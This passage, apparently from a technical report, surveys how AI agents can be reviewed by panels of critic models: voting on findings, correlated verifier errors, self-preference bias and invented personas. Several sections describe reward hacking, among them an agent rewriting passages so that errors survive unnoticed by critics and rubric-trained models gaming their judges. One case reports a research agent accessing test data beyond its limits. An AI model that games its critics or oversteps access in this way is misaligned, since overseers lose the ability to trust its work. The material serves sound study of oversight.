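The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from only ten papers and depend heavily on which model does the matching. Of 45,568 pairs of concerns, Sol counted 660 as matches and DeepSeek counted eight. A concern that matches no human review may still be valid. For example, one unmatched concern was that a paper had extracted answers from two kinds of model in different ways, which could have distorted the comparison between them.

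Ranking findings is therefore a separate problem, and a fixed limit on their number is risky. Limiting only the minor findings is safer. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for its reviewing product, suggests telling the reviewer to post at most five minor comments and give only a count of the rest.

### Checking each finding

Anthropic's own programmers use the third procedure in the table. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes how changes to Claude Code, the company's programming agent, pass through review:

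1. Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reads the change in a fresh context.
2. Several agents look for bugs in parallel.
3. Other agents vote on each finding, and the system ranks the survivors by severity.
4. A separate review looks for security problems. Open findings from either review block the change.
5. A classifier judges the risk and decides whether no person, one person or two must approve the change.

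The vote in step 3 differs from counting how many agents reported a finding, because every verifier has to consider it. An error that only one agent noticed can still get every vote.

Anthropic's *triage*, a set of instructions for sorting reports of security flaws, shows how such a vote can work. The system first merges duplicates, meaning findings where fixing one would also fix the other. By default, three verifiers then examine each remaining finding. Each starts with an empty context, assumes the report is wrong and reads the code without seeing the other verifiers' reasoning. If the verifiers reach no majority on a finding, the user can choose to drop it or keep it for a person to test. The automatic mode drops it, which is a poor default for a panel meant to catch unusual errors.

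From June to September 2026, the number of changes that the Claude Code team accepted more than doubled, while the share it had to undo fell by more than 40%. Tests, staged releases and human approval may have contributed, so these figures don't show how much the voting helped. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. But engineers may ignore a bad comment without marking it, and the figure leaves out any real bugs that the verifiers rejected.

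The verifiers can also make the same mistakes. If each one wrongly rejects 20% of real findings, a majority vote of three independent verifiers wrongly rejects 10.4%, but three that always err together still reject 20%. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the programmer paddo (2026) objects that every reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude. In paddo's own records, models from other companies carried out 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of those reviews found at least one serious bug that Claude then confirmed. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong.

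These figures are rough. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, one of which accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews, and some of the bugs were introduced after Claude's review. paddo also didn't compare these reviews with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. Still, the figures are a reason to use at least one verifier from another model family.

When a test can settle the question, it is better than a vote. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends differential tests for moving old programs to new systems, which run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. If a critic reports that a function translated from Python 2 now returns 2.5 instead of 2, the agent can run both versions to check, without relying on any verifier's memory of how division works in either version of Python.

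Confirming a finding doesn't guarantee a better draft. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one agent wrote code, another reviewed it and a third acted on the comments. The reviewer raised legitimate issues, but the average score didn't change significantly. Reviews can also go on for too long. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one change at Anthropic went through more than 50 rounds overnight. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

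### When every critic approves

Checking findings can't recover an error that nobody reported. *JuryProbe* therefore checks approvals. In its main tests, three small models from different families judged short factual claims without sources, and the method worked as follows:

1. The judges assess false claims from a labelled sample.
2. The researchers calculate how strongly the judges' misses correlate, and how much more often all three accept a false claim than they would if they erred independently.
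3. If both figures exceed fixed limits and chance is an unlikely explanation, every later claim that a majority accepts goes back to the same judges with a trusted source.
4. Rejections stand without a check.

The table shows the results for claims in which the researchers had altered a number.

| What goes to a check against sources | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Extra judgements per 300 claims |
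|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Claims the judges disagree about | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| Claims a majority accepts | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| Every claim | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Many systems check a claim further only when reviewers disagree. In this test, that would have let through a fifth of the false claims, because all three judges had accepted them. Checking approvals caught them all, but the panel still rejected 42% of the true claims because its rejections weren't checked. If sources are easy to obtain, checking every verdict is clearly better.

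The perfect scores are a best case, because the sources directly contradicted the altered claims. When a simple search tool chose the sources for scientific claims, the share of false claims accepted fell from 21.1% to about 2%, but the share of true claims accepted also fell, from 59.5% to about 30%. When claims contradicted themselves, checking every claim against a source instead raised the share of false ones accepted from 1.3% to 13.8%.

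When all its critics approve a draft, an agent could apply this by checking the claims the conclusion depends on. For the shop, it could compare the sales total with bank deposits even if no critic questioned the total.

### A finding from only one critic

In Parsa and Rezaei's larger comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek each wrote 32 concerns about each of 93 papers. Sol alone covered 265 of the human concerns, and DeepSeek alone covered 347. A rule that required both models to report a concern would have deleted all 612. A lone finding should therefore go to a check:

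1. Record which critic made the finding and what evidence it had.
2. Give the checker the same evidence. A checker that hasn't seen the conversation with the retail chain has no way to confirm that the agent answered the wrong question.
3. Run a test or look up the source if that can settle the matter. Otherwise, ask verifiers in fresh contexts, including one from a different model family from the critics that missed the problem.
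4. If the result is still unclear, leave the draft unchanged. Show the finding to a person if the error would be serious, and drop it if it would be trivial.

The agent can still use the number of critics that reported a finding to decide which findings to check first. When it can check only a few, it should also consider how much harm each error would do. For example, it should check a single critic's report that the forecast leaves out £70,000 of sales before a spelling mistake that all five critics noticed. If the critics agree on the facts but disagree about values, such as how much the village's pharmacy counter matters, no checker can settle the disagreement, and the chain should decide.

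## Can an agent choose its own critics?

An agent that handles many kinds of work may need a different panel for each task, with no developer available to choose one. Existing systems differ in how much of the choice they leave to the agent.

Some designers choose the whole panel in advance. *Discuss More, Comment Less* (2026) describes seven agents that review research papers. Each has a set role, and most have their own checklist. The "senior academic expert", for example, looks at a paper's motivation and contribution, whatever the paper is about.

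Other designers define the seats on the panel and let agents work out the details. *MAC-AMP* (2026), a system for designing antimicrobial peptides (short proteins that kill microbes), has three reviewers that run on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Perplexity. The reviewers draft the labels and weights for their assessments, and human specialists finalise them.

An agent can also invent the entire panel for each task. This is the most flexible arrangement and the riskiest.

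### Panels that a model invents

An early example is Solo Performance Prompting, from Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*. A single prompt, with two worked examples, tells a model to:

1. list the participants whose expertise the task needs, plus a leader called "AI Assistant"
2. have each participant share what it knows about the task
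3. write a draft as the leader, criticise it as the other participants, and revise it until all of them are satisfied.

One task asked for a story that combined facts about a video game, the Harry Potter films and the albums of the singer Jay Chou. GPT-4 invented a "Jay Chou fan" persona, which supplied a song title and later checked that the story used it correctly. The table shows GPT-4's scores.

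| Task | Plain answer | One round of self-criticism | Invented personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story with the answers to five trivia questions | 74.6% | 73.9% | 79.9% |
| Story with the answers to ten trivia questions | 77.0% | 76.9% | 84.7% |
| Word-guessing game | 75.4% | 64.6% | 79.0% |
| Logic puzzles | 57.7% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

GPT-4 scored 65.8% on the logic puzzles when asked to reason step by step, so longer reasoning may explain most of the gain there. A version with two fixed personas, "AI Assistant" and "Expert", did worse on every task, but it sometimes stopped before giving an answer, so the choice of personas doesn't explain the whole gap. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B didn't benefit from inventing personas.

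These scores measure the quality of the finished answers, not how many errors the personas caught. One model also wrote every persona's part in one continuous text, so no critic had a fresh context.

In a later method, from *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025), the model wrote several interpretations of a question instead of inventing a cast of characters. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientific research agent that can choose its own hypotheses but doesn't invent its reviewer. Its designers built in a review agent that periodically critiques its work.

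### The assumption that the agent doesn't notice

An agent that invents its own panel has to guess where its work might be wrong, and it guesses using the same understanding of the task that it used to do the work. The agent that thought the retail chain wanted to know whether to close its shop might choose a finance director, a property lawyer and a personnel manager to check the costs of closing, the lease and the redundancy payments. These are sensible critics for a closure plan, but none of them would ask whether the chain wanted advice on closing, because the agent never doubted that it did.

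A panel that the agent chooses itself is weakest on the tasks where the agent most needs it. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks, misreads the goal in ten of them, and includes a critic that checks the goal on 80 of its panels. If its choice of critics were unrelated to its mistakes, that critic would review about eight of the ten misread tasks. But the agent will tend to add the critic when the goal seems doubtful, and the goals it misread may have seemed clear. If 78 of the critic's 80 reviews are of tasks that the agent understood, the critic reviews only two of the ten that it misread. A developer who only counted how often the agent included the critic would not notice the difference, because the rate is 80% in both cases.

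Critics from several model families can still miss the same problems if they all work from the same incomplete list of questions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical questions by rewarding it for meeting written criteria. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared its answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when judging by the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without them.

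The trained model's answers were more complete, but the judges found them less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. In a sample of the criteria, about 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% went to checking accuracy or penalising unwanted content. The judges' preferences don't prove quality, but the reversal shows how much a shared list of criteria, such as an agent's instructions to its critics, can steer a mixed panel.

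### Random, fixed and outside-chosen seats

Drawing critics at random from a pool keeps the agent's beliefs from affecting which ones are picked. Suppose a pool of 40 critics contains one that would notice the misread goal. A random panel of five includes that critic 12.5% of the time, which is poor protection for a single important task. Over ten separate draws, the chance of including it at least once is 74%. If the agent also wrote the pool and never thought of that critic, the chance is zero.

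Random draws also cover a pool unevenly. *Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho et al., 2026) compared ways of assembling sets of personas, using embeddings to measure how similar their descriptions were. A random set had a member within a chosen distance of 59% of the personas in the pool, while a set that an algorithm picked for coverage reached 90%. On open-ended prompts, personas that a model had evolved to differ from one another produced answers almost twice as far apart as random personas did. But the study measured the variety of creative answers and did not test whether the personas would catch different errors.

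A fixed seat on the panel protects better against a known kind of mistake, because the agent can't leave that critic out. If one critic always compares the work with the original conversation, it is present for all ten misreadings. Farrag's reviewers caught almost every contradiction of an earlier agreement when they had the conversation and almost none when they didn't. But fixed seats cover only the mistakes their designer foresaw.

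A person or model outside the task can also choose the panel, but the choice depends on what they read first. Someone who starts from the closure plan will probably pick critics for a closure plan, while someone who starts from the chain's request may notice that the plan answers a different question. A second model may still misread the request in the same way the agent did. If the agent misreads the goals of ten tasks and the second model misreads five of them in the same way, letting the second model choose the panel protects only the other five tasks.

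Queen and colleagues' system has such outside reviewers, called "audit agents". They take no part in the research, but they can read its full record and rerun analyses for the scientist in charge. In one case, they revealed that the research agent had accessed test data while developing a model, which a reviewer that saw only the final report could easily have missed. The researchers went back to an earlier checkpoint, tightened the agent's restrictions and repeated the affected work.

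### Bias towards familiar models

An agent may also choose critics that resemble it. Many models rate their own text above equally good text from others, a bias called self-preference. When GPT-5.6 Sol shortened lists of review comments, it almost always kept its own. An agent that chooses critics by comparing sample reviews could show the same bias.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the preference extends to other models in the same family. Judges from four families compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, making 9,312 judgements in total. No judge assessed its own answers. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and if it picked a different winner the second time, each answer got half a point.

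A judge that favours its own family may simply be right that those answers are better. The study therefore held the answers fixed and changed the judge:

family preference = support from the same-family judge − average support from the other three judges

| Family | Same-family judge | Other three judges | Preference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
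| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

(The last column uses unrounded figures.) The more obvious method, comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, is misleading. It put Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's at about zero, mostly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

The preference may come from familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, and on average the judges gave pieces of same-family answers about twice the probability they gave pieces of other answers. Accounting for this reduced the statistical effect of family by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as proof that familiarity causes the preference, since a judge might find a text both easier to predict and better. Adding human quality ratings to the analysis barely changed the effect.

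A panel with a judge from the same model family as one of the candidates gave a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Answer order was a bigger problem, since the judges changed their pick 55.4% of the time when the answers swapped places. The study covered only older open models, so it is uncertain how strongly current models prefer their own family.

If familiarity causes the bias, hiding the critics' names won't remove it, because the agent reacts to the text itself. Choosing critics by how many known errors they find is safer.

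### Working until every critic approves

Even a well-chosen panel becomes less informative once an agent works to satisfy it. Suppose a draft has ten errors and the critics report nine. The agent fixes seven and rewrites the other two passages so that the errors remain but no critic notices them. The panel now approves a draft with three errors. Training on the critics' approval makes this worse, because the agent learns which rewrites hide errors and repeats them on later tasks.

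Researchers first studied the problem with reward models, which learn from people's preferences to score a language model's answers. A language model is reward hacking when it earns higher scores without giving better answers. A natural defence is to combine the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that ensembles almost always did better than a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, though, fully preventing reward hacking also required a small penalty on the language model for drifting from its original version.

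Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They built ensembles of five reward models and used them to pick the best of several summaries. Summaries chosen with a single reward model beat the original model's summaries 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in the last stage of training, and to 90% with one whose members had differed from the start of training.

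Five kinds of reward hacking survived even in the more varied ensembles, because all the members made the same mistake. A model trained to be helpful, for example, put about half of its answers in list form, compared with 8% in the human preference data. One trained to write good summaries doubled their length. Another, rewarded for factual accuracy, wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave it fewer chances to make errors.

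*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why adding critics doesn't remove an error they all share. As an ensemble grows, its members' independent errors average out, but their shared error remains in the ensemble's score. In the paper's model, ideal training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score/λ), where a smaller λ lets the model move further from its original behaviour. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at first, but every critic overrates one of them by a point. After training, that answer is e^(1/λ) times as likely as the other, which is 2.7 times if λ is 1 and 55 times if λ is 0.25, no matter how many critics share the error.

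Better critics help more. Mahmoud and colleagues used the weak GPT-4o-mini to judge a model in training on medical questions, and tracked the criteria that the judge newly counted as met. The share of these that three stronger judges all rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. One common error was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement. Pairing the two judges would therefore still miss many of the same kinds of error.

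Another defence is to keep changing what the critics check. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly left out some of the criteria at each step of training. When the criteria for science questions stayed fixed, answer quality, as judged by a stronger model, fell 21.5 points from its peak. Leaving out about half of the criteria at each step reduced the fall to 16.4 points.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken this defence. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results when they dropped similar criteria as a group. By the same reasoning, a developer who rotates critics between rounds should rotate out near-identical critics together.

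Secrecy may also help. The organisers of an AI review system for a 2026 conference withheld its exact prompts, partly to stop people tailoring papers to them, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). To find out what an author model learns from its critics, a developer could plant known biases in a judge and study how training exploits them, as *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. A simpler precaution is to keep one critic out of the revision rounds and consult it only at the end, because a critic's approval is no longer an independent check once the author model has revised in response to that critic.

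### What the agent can add

There is still a good case for letting the agent choose some of its critics. It has read the files and knows which methods it tried, so it can name specialists that a designer would not have foreseen. A fixed panel can also fit a new task badly. For example, the seven reviewers for research papers could contribute little to a review of a shop's lease or the rules for closing a pharmacy counter.

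General-purpose critics may also be easier to satisfy without improving the work. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can meet a criterion such as "well-organized" by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the content. Late in training with the fixed list, their model's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. A critic that checks the break date in this shop's lease is harder to satisfy with formatting alone.

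A sensible compromise is to let the agent add critics but not remove or rewrite the fixed ones. For the shop, the agent could add a property lawyer and a pharmacist. Before seeing the plan, a fixed critic would read the chain's request and write down what the chain asked for, so that the agent's interpretation couldn't influence the critic's.
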